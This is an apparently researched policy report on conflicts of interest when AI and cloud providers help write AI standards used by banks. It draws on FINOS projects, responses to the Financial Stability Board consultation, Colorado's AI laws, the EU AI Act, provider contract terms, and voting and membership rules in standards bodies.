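# Conflicts of interest when AI providers help write the standards their customers use

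## Who writes AI standards, and where the conflict of interest lies

An AI standard is a written set of requirements or recommended practices for building, buying, testing or running AI systems. Deployers, which are banks, hospitals and other firms that use AI in their own business, use these standards to decide which risks to look for in an AI product and what to do about each one. Providers, the companies that sell AI models or the cloud services the models run on, help write many of these standards.

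In a recent example from banking, the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS) launched a project called Common Controls for AI Services on 24 June 2025. FINOS is a nonprofit within the Linux Foundation where banks and technology companies develop shared software and standards. A control is a specific measure that reduces a risk, such as testing a model after each update. FINOS (2025) listed BMO, Citi, Morgan Stanley, RBC and Bank of America as participating banks, with Goldman Sachs in support. Companies that sell to banks also joined, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Red Hat and several smaller software vendors and consultancies.

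The members set out to write baseline controls that would work on any cloud, and software to check automatically whether a bank's systems comply. They started from Common Cloud Controls, a similar project for ordinary cloud services such as storage and databases, which Citi had contributed to FINOS in 2023. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that the new controls would stay separate from FINOS's AI Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and mitigations. CIO Dive also reported that banks were writing such documents because regulators had given them little clear direction on AI.

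Twenty days before the launch, FINOS had announced that Microsoft would be the first cloud provider on its Governing Board. Allison Nachtigal, the Microsoft vice president who took the seat, said the new project called for open standards "defined in collaboration with our customers". The banks are Microsoft's customers, and every control in the finished text will create work for the provider, the bank, or both.

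### The chain from model developer to deployer

Few firms build an AI product alone. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, give the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a large language model. The app's maker fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on specialised data from two hospitals. A cloud company typically hosts the result, and a clinic buys it. The app's maker is a downstream system maker, a firm that builds a product on a provider's model.

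| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data and methods, its own test results | The model, the timing of updates, the licence terms |
| Cloud host | The machines, the network, access records | Capacity, platform security, the range of models on offer |
| Downstream system maker | Its own code, instructions and fine-tuning data | The product, and the choice of model underneath it |
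| Deployer | Its own staff, clients and results | Who uses the product, for which decisions, with what human checks |

The EU's AI Act uses the word "provider" differently. Under the Act, the provider of an AI system is often the downstream company that makes the system, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system also becomes its provider. A bank that buys a model and reworks it can be a "provider" under the Act while remaining another company's customer.

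Each company can see only a short way up the chain. Hopkins and colleagues draw the chain as a graph, with a point for each model or dataset and an arrow from each one to whatever a firm made from it. A firm that can see *m* steps upstream cannot see interactions between components further away than that. For example, if the data behind the base model also went into the supposedly separate fine-tuning data, the product may be overconfident on that material, and its maker has no reason to check. System prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before any user's question, cause a similar problem because every company in the chain can add its own but cannot see what the others have added. According to *Position is Power* (2025), if a model starts to treat one group of clients worse, a company cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompts, earlier ones or the combination.

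Control is just as scattered across the supply chain. A developer's update can break products further down, and a downstream firm that cannot undo an upstream choice can only change supplier. Yet the deployer usually answers to the regulator. It may not know about a risk because its suppliers keep the information confidential, because they did not notice the risk either, or because the risk appears only when the parts run together. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives these reasons and proposes leaving primary responsibility with the deployer while recognising the suppliers' part according to their contribution, knowledge and control.

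The same company often belongs in more than one of the table's four rows. A cloud host may also train models, sell finished applications and own part of a model developer. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, extracted business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and found reports of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in every month from November 2022 to October 2026. A cloud company's representative in a standards group may therefore have an interest in models as well as in hosting. The paper's data also suggest that customers have few providers to choose from. Among 1,204 companies with model-related ties, the most connected tenth account for about 85% of the ties. This share is a rough guide to market power, since it counts publicised relationships and the search began from 36 model providers. Cen and colleagues think a measure based on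 revenue would probably show more concentration.

### The groups that write AI standards

Formal standards bodies have accreditation or government recognition and issue standards under fixed procedures. The main international body for AI is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 standards experts about this system for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* They report that SC 42 has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and that an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write. The European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to support the AI Act.

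A consortium is a membership group, usually funded by company fees, that works outside the formal system. FINOS and the Agentic AI Foundation, both part of the Linux Foundation, are examples. The Agentic AI Foundation looks after the Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Its leaders describe their job as keeping such technologies from evolving under "the proprietary control of a few companies". The chair of its governing board is a director at AWS. Consortia work faster than formal bodies and, as Roberts and Ziosi observe, more closely with the companies that build advanced AI. Some draw mainly on deployers. According to KPMG, more than 100 financial entities, from community banks to multinationals, took part in the Cyber Risk Institute's AI risk management framework for financial services.

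Governments also convene groups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. White reports in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* that American organisations rely on these texts because the country has a patchwork of state AI laws and no general federal AI law. NIST takes comments from industry but decides the wording itself.

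Finally, a company can write a text alone. Microsoft publishes a shared responsibility model for AI on its Azure cloud, which divides security duties between Microsoft and its customers. Nachtigal placed the FINOS controls within "the shared responsibility model" too, so the consortium's text and Microsoft's may partly overlap.

Specifications also move between organisations, so the body that publishes a standard may not have written it. Anthropic wrote the Model Context Protocol as its own specification before the consortium took it over. ISO and IEC allow outside organisations to submit finished specifications for approval. Roberts and Ziosi warn that such shortcuts risk corporate capture because the text gets less rigorous scrutiny.

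### Where provider and deployer interests meet and part

Banks and providers want many of the same things from a shared text. Borella (2025), who manages the AI programme at FINOS, makes this case in *The Future of Compliance Will Be Built in the Open*. A large global bank may have 15,000 to 20,000 active controls, every bank has its own list, and every provider has to answer each list separately. With a common list, the bank can stop maintaining thousands of private mappings and the provider can answer once. Borella suggests that duplicated work wastes $15–30 billion a year worldwide, assuming that 5–10% of the industry's compliance spending is duplication. He offers no measurement to support that percentage, though the basic point about repeated paperwork is hard to dispute. Both sides also benefit from faster adoption and from avoiding security breaches.

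The interests of AI providers and their customers conflict over cost, liability, disclosure and ease of switching, and a single control can raise all four issues. One example is a requirement that someone test a model after each update. If the provider runs the tests, it can pay once for checks that serve all its customers. If each bank runs its own, the provider saves money, but the industry's total cost grows with the number of banks. Banks have to run some tests themselves anyway, since only the bank knows how it uses the model. The party that the standard assigns the tests to is also easier to blame when an update causes a loss. A provider therefore has a financial reason to prefer wording that gives the customer more to do. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes allocating liability for a failure to the party that controls the layer where it arose, and adds that recording a customer as the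 system's owner does not by itself make that customer responsible for layers it cannot control.

The bank can test well only if it knows what changed, so the control also raises the question of what providers should disclose. Providers guard this information, sometimes with good reason, because competitors and attackers could use it. If the tests turn out badly, the bank also needs to be able to switch providers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how model providers that bundle in developer tools and deployment pipelines can lock their customers in. A control that depends on one cloud's features makes this lock-in worse. FINOS's promise of technology-neutral controls favours the banks because they can leave more easily if any cloud can satisfy the control. It probably also favours smaller providers over the largest.

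Neither providers nor their customers all share the same interests. Large enterprise customers can press a provider for better terms in a private contract, but a small bank mostly cannot, so it has a greater need for a good public standard. Banks and providers may also share an interest that conflicts with those of people who have no part in writing the standard. Borella lists the chance to "agree standards which get ahead of the regulation" among the benefits of collaboration. A standard that spared both the bank and its supplier an expensive check could please everyone who wrote it and still leave the bank's clients less protected.

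### Conflict of interest and capture

A conflict of interest exists when someone with a duty to a shared purpose also gains from a particular outcome. Showing the role and the stake is enough to establish a conflict, but it does not prove misconduct. Microsoft has a conflict, regardless of the controls' content, because it sits on the board of the foundation that houses them and sells services that they cover. The banks also have a conflict, since they are helping to write a text by which supervisors and clients may later judge them.

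Showing that the conflict also changed the text requires earlier drafts, the name of whoever proposed an edit, the reasons they gave, and some idea of what the group would otherwise have written. Outsiders can seldom get this evidence. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who proposes standards or helps draft them, which is one reason they relied on interviews. Open-source projects such as FINOS's keep better records because contributors submit their edits in public, but those records don't show risks that nobody raised.

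To show harm, a critic also has to compare how firms that followed the altered text fared with how they would have fared under a realistic alternative, including whether they lost more money or carried more risk. Capture, in the strict sense, is an outcome in which a rule serves a participating industry instead of the people it was meant to serve. A membership list is not enough to prove capture, which requires evidence that the industry shaped the rule and that the rule fails those people.

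In the FINOS case the conflict of interest is plain, but capture is unproven, and some evidence points away from provider control. Moffat (2026), in *Common Cloud Controls (CCC)*, announced a steering committee for the parent project with members from Citi, LSEG, Morgan Stanley, RBC and BlackRock, and said that it would give the industry a "clear, collective voice to cloud service providers". Red Hat and Scott Logic support the committee; Moffat did not list Microsoft, Google or AWS. In June 2026 FINOS set up an AI Fund to direct its AI work, and the four board members it lists are all from financial firms. Morgan Stanley told FINOS that it uses the AI Governance Framework when it takes on new vendors, so the framework places demands on suppliers. All of this evidence comes from FINOS and its members, and committee membership does not show who drafts the controls. Still, the arrangement looks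 at least as much like customers organising to bargain with their suppliers as like suppliers writing their customers' rules.

A standard can also favour providers without anyone acting in bad faith. An engineer at a cloud provider may see customers misconfigure their accounts every week but almost never see a bank struggle with an unexplained change in a model's answers. When the group writing the standard asks what goes wrong, the engineer will list customer errors, and the resulting controls will be tasks for customers. The bank's staff would list other failures, but they may not know enough about the model to propose a control that the provider could carry out.

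This gap in knowledge is also the best argument for including providers when standards are written. The developer knows how it trained the model and what an update changed. Without that knowledge, a committee can write controls that are impossible to carry out or that check the wrong thing. FINOS gave an example of the second problem in its reply to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. FINOS objected to "chain-of-thought logging", the practice of storing the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. It asked for records of decisions and actions instead, because the stated reasoning may not reflect what the model did. A bank that kept the reasoning as an audit record could be relying on a false account. The change would also suit any provider that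 prefers to keep its models' reasoning private, though the objection may still be sound. The reply does not attribute the proposal to any particular member.

Leaving providers out also has drawbacks. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that some established technology companies had great influence in the formal standards bodies, while OpenAI and several other advanced AI developers were largely absent, so committees were writing about language models without some of the people who build them. Providers' expertise is a reason to have them explain their systems and comment on drafts, but a much weaker reason to let them settle the final wording.

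## What providers and deployers ask for when they argue separately

A joint standard contains only what both sides agreed on. The separate requests that banks and AI providers make to governments show more clearly what each side wanted.

A small piece of evidence comes from a workshop on AI and financial stability held on 29 October 2025. Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), ran it with the finance ministry, the central bank and the Global Risk Institute. According to OSFI's workshop report, *FIFAI II*, more than 50 people attended from financial firms, regulators, universities and business. The organisers asked them, "What action would most strengthen resilience against third-party risks?" Each could choose two answers.

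| Answer | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Legislation covering AI service providers | 52% |
| Common testing and certification | 44% |
| Enhanced disclosure requirements | 33% |
| Moving AI models to alternative suppliers | 27% |
| Mandatory incident reporting | 4% |

OSFI does not give the number of votes or split them by type of participant. In a room of about 50, 52% is roughly 26 people, and some of them may have been regulators voting for more regulatory power. Participants could not vote to leave the rules unchanged. In another poll that day, on policy and oversight in general, 28% chose third-party oversight and 35% chose governance of AI models and agents, so support for regulating providers seems to depend on the other options offered. Participants generally agreed that firms should remain free to choose their suppliers. The survey suggests that regulating providers is a mainstream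 idea among Canadian finance experts, but it is poor evidence of what banks want.

### What banks ask of providers

Banks stated their own views more fully in 2026, when the Financial Stability Board consulted on its draft sound practices for AI. The draft gives financial firms a set of voluntary practices to choose from, and banks expect their supervisors to draw on it. The Financial Stability Board (2026) took comments from 10 June to 22 July and published more than 120 responses.

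The banks' most common complaint is that they cannot find out enough about the models they buy. The Institute of International Finance's *Response to Consultation* draws on the association's annual survey of financial firms. In 2025, 58% of them required the same level of validation, or checking that a model works as intended, for bought models as for models they had built. In practice the checks on bought models were often less thorough. In the 2026 survey more than half of the firms still could not validate both kinds equally, and most reported limits on four things:

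- details of the model's architecture
- information about updates and retraining
- access to training data
- the ability to test the model's performance independently

The Institute lobbies for these firms and gives no sample size for the figures, but other bank groups describe the same problem, and several propose standard labels to solve it. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026), writing jointly for large American and foreign banks, suggest "nutritional labels", data cards or an "AI Bill of Materials" that would let a bank judge the quality of a provider's data. They want regulators to standardise these disclosures.

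Banks also want to know when a model changes. The Institute of International Finance reports that providers increasingly add AI features and model updates to existing products without telling clients beforehand. Small banks may encounter AI mainly through such changes. The Independent Community Bankers of America's *Response to Consultation* describes banks that inherit AI risks when their core banking software supplier adds a feature built on a model the banks did not choose. The Global Financial Markets Association, or GFMA (2026), asks the Board to encourage providers to disclose material model changes in good time. The American Bankers Association's *ABA Comment Letter to the Financial Stability Board* (2026) goes further, asking for both notice and a chance to opt out of a supplier's AI functions. ICI Global, which represents investment funds, adds that a change in a model's functions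 or access terms could disrupt a firm even when the market has many suppliers.

The American Bankers Association says that many suppliers resist monitoring and audits as unduly burdensome, particularly where the supplier uses AI for its own purposes and the bank is exposed only indirectly. It also considers surveys of suppliers not enough to verify what they do. Yet it asks for lower documentation expectations in these indirect cases, and for voluntary standards and certification for the AI supply chain, rather than asking the Board to demand a right of audit. The Independent Community Bankers of America also wants permission to rely on qualified providers and independent assurance. This request is sensible for a bank with no staff who could audit a language model, but it makes the bank's safety depend on who writes the certification standard and who pays the certifier.

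All these requests stem from a lack of bargaining power. GFMA warns that financial firms may be unable to win protective contract terms from AI providers, and that growing reliance on a few providers weakens their position further. Even JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, recommends in its *Response to Consultation* that policymakers expect suppliers to maintain "baseline minimum controls" and share enough information with customers. Its security chief, Patrick Opet, had already complained that dependence on a small set of leading software providers leaves organisations "with little choice", QA Financial reported.

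A bank's threat to leave its provider is also weak. The draft practices suggest that a bank should have an exit strategy, such as another provider or a return to manual work. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers reply that a substitute model may perform differently and bring new biases, and that sometimes no viable substitute exists. The Institute of International Finance adds that nobody keeps enough staff in reserve to take over high-volume automated work by hand. Both points are plausible, but accepting them would excuse banks from a safeguard against the dependence they complain about.

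In their responses, the bank associations ask both for providers to do more and for supervisors to expect less of banks. UK Finance (2026) wants the Board to state that the practices rely partly on provider cooperation, and to match its expectations to the information that firms can realistically get. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers want each responsibility to go to whoever is best placed to manage the risk. If both requests succeed, a check moves from the bank to the provider, but if supervisors only expect less of banks, the bank stops doing the check and nobody takes it over.

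The second half is also easier to grant, because the Financial Stability Board can soften its own text but cannot order a model developer to disclose anything. The American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers want US regulators to use existing powers, including those under the Bank Service Company Act, to get more transparency from suppliers. Others ask for less; GFMA, for example, wants standard disclosures encouraged but opposes prescriptive requirements that some providers might find infeasible.

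### Where the providers' views appear

Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the Financial Stability Board's list of respondents. They may have stayed out because the practices address financial firms, but they still had a stake in the subject. On 10 July, while the consultation was open, the UK designated AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle as critical third parties to its financial system (techUK, 2026).

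Trade bodies that represent technology companies did respond. techUK's *Response to Consultation*, whose examples include Microsoft and Google Cloud deployments, concedes much of the banks' case. It says procurement teams at techUK's member companies find liability "increasingly unplaceable" once a model developer, a cloud host, a software vendor and a bank are all involved. It adds that a bank's compliance team may have approved a system the team could not fully audit.

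techUK proposes different remedies from the banks, though. It suggests that insurers could reward good governance with better cover and lower premiums, as they have done in cyber security. It also wants continuous assurance instead of periodic tests, and a fixed schedule for reviewing the practices. It does not ask that model providers be required to disclose information, announce changes or accept audits. Insurance could help, but a bank that buys the policy pays for the risk unless the insurer can recover its losses from the provider.

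The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has both technology providers and financial firms as members, so its position is already a compromise. Its *Response to Consultation* (2026) accepts that banks face risks when suppliers cannot disclose confidential information, and asks that any explainability requirement acknowledge this limit and preserve proprietary information. Supervisors would then make allowances for banks that cannot get this information, and providers would not have to disclose it.

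The Chamber had taken similar positions before. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) told the US telecommunications agency that there were "strong apprehensions" about mandatory third-party audits, partly because audit practices and the supply of auditors were immature. A year later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to draft federal guidance for model developers, arguing that it could restrict deployers' access to advanced open-source models. The Chamber was using deployers' interests to argue for lighter expectations of developers. The argument has some merit because deployers do benefit from open models, but they also benefit from knowing what a developer has tested.

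Providers and deployers both use the phrase "distinguish between developers and deployers", which makes their positions sound closer than they are. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, urged the Federal Trade Commission to draw this distinction and to create safe harbours for companies that add safety guardrails in good faith. The Independent Community Bankers want the distinction because a bank's ability to test or explain a model depends on its place in the supply chain. Drawing the distinction does not settle which duties each side has, since a rule could separate the two roles and still put nearly all the work on either of them.

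FINOS, the consortium that includes both banks and providers, made different requests from either group. In its answers to the Board's questions, it asked the Board to recognise open, machine-readable control libraries and to encourage firms to use risk taxonomies that neutral open-source consortia maintain, and it offered its own framework as an example. It did not request provider disclosure, notice of model changes or audit rights. One would expect these omissions if joint membership keeps out requests that divide the members. Another possible explanation is that FINOS used the consultation to promote its own tools. It also sent the Board a separate letter, so its answers are only part of its submission.

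### The dispute over developer and deployer duties in Colorado

Legislators have had to settle the same question in binding law. In May 2024 Colorado enacted SB 24-205, a broad law on AI in consequential decisions such as lending, hiring and housing. It required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Developers also had to give deployers documentation and tell the attorney general about discrimination they discovered. Deployers had more duties. They had to run a risk management programme, complete impact assessments, notify consumers and offer a way to appeal. A bank met the law's requirements if its regulator already examined it under substantially equivalent rules.

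Businesses that used AI objected at once. In an open letter in June 2024, Governor Jared Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise the law, partly to focus it on developers of high-risk systems and relieve smaller companies that only used AI inside other firms' software.

Developers resisted taking on more of the liability. At a special session in August 2025, Rodriguez proposed a replacement bill that would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for some violations, so an injured person could have recovered the full loss from either one. Technology companies opposed the idea, negotiations failed, and the legislature instead postponed the 2024 law until June 2026.

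Colorado has since enacted a replacement, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers summarise with approval how it divides duties between developers and deployers. Developers must describe the categories of training data, the known limitations and the proper use of their systems, and must notify deployers of material updates. Deployers must notify consumers, explain adverse outcomes, keep records, correct data and offer meaningful human review on request.

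Deployers therefore gained documentation and notice of changes, both of which bank associations were asking for elsewhere, though this does not prove that bank lobbying produced the clauses. The two associations' summary lists neither the 2024 law's duty of reasonable care nor its impact assessments, which would have made firms look for discrimination before it hurt anyone. The new law gives deployers better information about what they buy and consumers a remedy after a bad decision, with less emphasis on prevention.

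### The EU AI Act: model makers or their customers

The EU had this argument between 2021 and 2023. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act tied most duties to a system's purpose, such as scoring loan applicants, which left the position of general-purpose models unclear. OpenAI told officials in a September 2022 paper that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, though customers could use it in high-risk ways. Perrigo (2023) reported this in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, an investigation for *Time*. He also reported that Google and Microsoft had argued that the strictest duties should fall on whichever company applied a model to a high-risk use.

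Serious arguments support that position. A model's maker cannot foresee every use, and treating every general-purpose model as a credit-scoring system would create pointless work. But the customer, who knows the use, can't fix the model. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for model makers instead of binding rules, partly to protect European developers.

Under the final Act, adopted in 2024, makers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. Makers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and secure them against attack. These duties have applied since August 2025. Most of the specific requirements for high-risk uses remain with the company that makes the finished system, which the Act calls the "provider", and with the deployer. The model makers failed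 to keep themselves out of the law, but they largely avoided responsibility for their customers' particular uses.

The European Parliament's 2023 text would have voided unfair contract terms that a supplier of AI tools or components imposed on a small firm, but the final AI Act has no such article. The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs, but leaves them to negotiate the details.

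### What standard contracts give the customer

A provider's standard contract shows how it wants to allocate risk more directly than a policy paper does, since the provider's own lawyers drafted it. The commercial terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 generally capped each side's liability at the fees the customer had paid over the previous twelve months, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a bank that pays $2 million a year and loses $50 million because of a faulty model update could recover at most $2 million, and exclusions for lost profits and other indirect losses could reduce that further. Providers can fairly answer that they don't control how much a customer risks and would have to charge much more for unlimited liability.

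Both companies also promised to cover a customer's losses from other parties' intellectual property claims, such as a publisher's claim that the model's output infringed its copyright. This indemnity did not cover a rejected borrower's discrimination claim or a regulator's fine, which are probably the larger worries for a lender. Microsoft offers a similar copyright commitment if customers keep certain safeguards in place.

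The terms on model changes were better for customers. Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and OpenAI let developers keep using a date-stamped version of a model for a time. Sixty days is short for a bank to test a replacement and approve it internally. The notice also goes only to direct customers, so a bank that uses the model through another company's fraud-detection product depends on that company to pass it on.

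For customers that cannot negotiate better terms, the value of a shared standard depends partly on the provider's published contract. Even if a framework makes both parties responsible for a control, the customer still bears most of a large loss if the contract caps the provider's liability at a year's fees. Banks that want to change who bears the risk would need to change the contract as well as the framework.

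### Where banks want lighter rules too

Banks often sound like their suppliers when discussing duties that protect the banks' own customers, and they argue for choice most readily when they are the customer. The American Bankers Association wants suppliers to notify banks of AI functions and let banks opt out of them. But the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers objected to a suggestion in the draft practices that banks let their customers opt out of AI, saying this may not be appropriate or practicable in all circumstances. These are different associations, and the two situations also differ, since a bank might have no manual alternative to its fraud detection system.

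The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers also caution against prescriptive human oversight duties, and the Institute of International Finance wants to rename the practice "human accountability and effective oversight". They argue that software can check all of an AI agent's activity while a person can only sample it, and that forced manual review wastes staff time on low-risk tasks. That may well be right for much routine work. The Institute of International Finance reports that 81% of the firms in its 2026 survey use AI to automate or support the governance of their models, which shows that the practice is popular but not how well it works. Rules that accept monitoring by software would save banks money and give AI providers another product to sell.

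Nearly every industry group also wants the practices to stay voluntary. The Managed Funds Association asks the Board to reinforce their "flexible, non-prescriptive intent", and GFMA wants case studies and named security frameworks treated as examples only. On the technology side, most members who contributed to techUK's (2024) response to the British government saw no need for a new national code on AI cyber security. This shared opposition to rigid rules is not necessarily self-serving, since a detailed checklist can go out of date within months as the technology changes. But it leaves nobody in the discussions to argue for strict rules on behalf of the banks' clients.

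Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, warns in its *Response to Consultation* that a voluntary menu can become a document that "validates whatever an institution was already doing". It cites a student lender that paid $2.5 million in July 2025 to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general. The lender's AI underwriting model had used default rates at applicants' colleges, which penalised graduates of historically Black colleges even when they had strong credit. Better disclosure between providers and deployers would not necessarily have helped those applicants, because the harm came from a factor the model used to judge them. A rule requiring lenders to test for such effects might have helped, and lenders would have had to pay for the testing.

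Finance Watch, a European public-interest group, concludes in its *Response to Consultation* that voluntary adoption will be insufficient and that governments should turn the practices into law. Better Markets also wants a named senior person at each bank to be accountable for every high-risk use of AI, and would not let that accountability pass to a vendor. The bank associations accept that banks remain accountable for how they use AI, but want supervisors to consider what a bank could not see or control. A rejected borrower has no contract with the model's developer, and so would have reason to prefer Better Markets' stricter version.

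## How membership, votes and drafting give a provider influence

A bank that wants notice of model changes can get that requirement into a shared standard only if someone proposes the control, drafts it, defends it against objections and keeps it in the next version. Each step takes time or money, and a large provider can usually spare more of both than all but the biggest banks. FINOS publishes enough of its rules and records for outsiders to follow most of these steps.

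### Paying to join and to propose

FINOS sells membership in tiers. Under its *Fintech Open Source Foundation Charter* (2024), a Platinum member pays $200,000 a year and appoints one person to the Governing Board. A Gold member pays $50,000, and the Gold members together elect up to five representatives. Silver members pay between $10,000 and $30,000, depending on their headcount, and together elect one representative. Every member must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which charges its own fee. A bank with 300 employees that joined as a Silver member would pay $40,000 a year in total and vote with the other Silver members for one representative on a board of about 22.

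Approved nonprofits and government bodies join FINOS free as associate members. They can take part in meetings and projects but have no vote on the board, so a consumer group could attend discussions without having a say in what FINOS funds.

Only members of FINOS may propose a new project, though anyone can contribute to an existing one. A small bank can therefore suggest a change to a control list for free, but it has to pay for membership before it can propose that FINOS write a new list.

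Membership fees matter less than staff time. Suppose a control would cost a provider $2 million a year in extra testing and save each of 200 banks $100,000. The banks would gain $20 million in total, ten times what the provider would lose. But the provider can justify paying a specialist $300,000 to argue against the control, and no single bank can justify spending that much to save $100,000. Each bank also does better if another bank pays. A consortium reduces this problem because banks can split the work, and a very large bank may gain enough to pay for a specialist alone. The disadvantage falls mostly on small and medium-sized deployers.

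Formal standards bodies give multinationals another advantage. Only countries vote in ISO, and a national committee sets each country's position. A provider with subsidiaries in the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan can put employees on all four committees and make the same argument in each. A regional bank can usually take part in only one. Critics have objected to the make-up of Europe's AI standards committee on similar grounds.

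### Writing the first draft

The first draft of a standard sets the terms, the headings and the list of problems to solve. Anyone who joins later has to persuade the group to change existing text, which is harder than proposing text where there is none. A company that donates a finished document before the others join has this advantage over them.

Providers often have suitable material ready because they already write security guidance for their customers. In 2025 Google announced that it would donate data from its Secure AI Framework to the Coalition for Secure AI, a consortium that works under the standards organisation OASIS. The data gave the other members a useful starting point, but it reflected how Google had already divided up the subject.

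Deployers can do the same, as Citi did with Common Cloud Controls. According to FINOS, more than 20 member firms soon took part, including Google Cloud. The project aimed partly to reduce the systemic risk from banks' dependence on a few cloud providers. A large cloud provider would probably not have chosen that aim for its own project.

After the first draft, an editor turns the group's comments into text. The editor cannot openly overrule the group but chooses the wording, and writing "should" instead of "must" can make a control optional. Standards groups rarely pay for this work, so it tends to go to someone whose employer will donate the hours. A provider's engineer may also be the best qualified candidate, which makes it awkward for other members to object.

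A current FINOS project on controls for software delivery shows that the important choices come early. At its August 2026 community call, FINOS (2026) reported that the group had defined 11 risks and drafted 20 controls. Its maintainers came from Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley, UBS and Kosli, a software vendor. The group was still looking for specialists in technology risk, compliance and internal audit, and for regulators, "to close validation gaps". These people will be commenting on a list drawn up mostly by bank staff, and they include the banks' own compliance departments.

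### Comments and upkeep

A contributor to a FINOS text submits each edit to a public repository as a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can discuss. Maintainers, the people with authority over a project's repository, then merge the edit into the text or reject it. Under FINOS's default policy for software projects, maintainers make the final decisions on technical matters, by consensus if possible and otherwise by vote. ISO working groups, by contrast, circulate their drafts and comments among members.

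The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards developers in the United States, also protects commenters. Under its *Essential Requirements*, a developer must consider every written objection, reply to the objector and show unresolved objections to the voting members. Objectors can appeal. A hospital with no vote can therefore make a group respond to its objections. But a provider with a standards department can submit many objections, and the group's volunteers have to answer each one.

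Standards can change after publication. An ANSI standard comes up for review at least every five years, but maintainers can change a FINOS text in any week. Frequent changes suit a subject that moves as fast as AI, but they also favour participants who are still involved a year later. A bank's engineer may have joined as a side project and since moved to another team, while a provider that employs standards staff can assign someone else.

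### Balance rules and vetoes

A group of providers may be too small to pass its own text but large enough to block someone else's. Formal bodies try to prevent this with a balance rule, which limits the share of votes one type of interest may hold. ANSI sorts voters into categories such as producers and users. Its *Essential Requirements* let one category make up at most a third of the voting group for a safety standard and less than a majority for other standards.

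Standards developers propose their own approval thresholds. ANSI's example requires a majority of the group to take part and at least two-thirds of those voting, excluding abstentions, to approve. A blocking minority is the smallest number of votes that can stop a text. If members cast *n* votes and approval takes *q*, the blocking minority is *n* − *q* + 1, because *n* − *q* votes against would still leave the *q* needed to approve.

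| Committee of 21 with a two-thirds threshold | Votes cast | Needed to approve | Needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 21 | 14 | 8 |
| Three members abstain or stay away | 18 | 12 | 7 |

The one-third limit allows the providers 7 of 21 seats, one short of a veto. If three other members do not vote, the 7 providers can block the text, even though the committee's membership still satisfies the balance rule. A provider bloc with full-time staff is unlikely to miss the vote, while deployers and academics with other jobs are the most likely to miss it.

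ANSI's limit for other standards is much weaker. Providers could hold 10 of the 21 seats without a majority. They couldn't approve a standard alone, but they would have two more seats than they need to block one at full attendance. A list of AI controls for banks would probably fall under this limit because it deals mainly with security, compliance and financial loss, not physical injury.

ISO's voting rules make blocking easier still. A draft international standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. If all 45 participating countries on ISO's AI committee vote and nobody else does, 16 countries can block a draft under the two-thirds rule, but only 12 are needed under the limit on negative votes. Twelve national committees are a lot for one company to win over, but an industry might manage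 it.

Deployers can use a veto too. Eight banks on the committee of 21 could block a text that made customers run every test. But if a vote fails, existing arrangements stay in place, and for most customers these are the provider's standard contract. A veto therefore usually helps the provider more than the bank.

### Who sits on the boards

ANSI's balance rule does not apply to a consortium such as FINOS. FINOS's charter limits companies under common ownership to two board representatives between them, but it sets no limit on providers as a group. It also allows the board to exclude applicants only on reasonable, non-discriminatory grounds. The balance between banks and providers therefore depends mostly on which companies choose to pay for membership.

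In June 2026, the latest minutes on FINOS's *Governing Board Minutes* page were from a meeting eighteen months earlier. FINOS's *Minutes of Meeting of the Governing Board of Fintech Open Source Foundation* (2024) list who attended that meeting, and later announcements name new representatives. The table also includes the founding premier sponsors of the Coalition for Secure AI, whose tier carries a seat on its governing board.

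| Group | Deployers | Providers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINOS: Platinum firms present, December 2024 | 8: BMO, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley, RBC, UBS, Wellington | 2: GitHub, Nvidia | 1: Protect AI |
| FINOS: new representatives announced, June 2025 to August 2026 | 6: DTCC, Fidelity, TD, LME Group, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America | 1: Microsoft | 2: Symphony, BrightQuery |
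| Coalition for Secure AI: founding premier sponsors, July 2024 | 1: PayPal | 4: Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia | 1: Intel |

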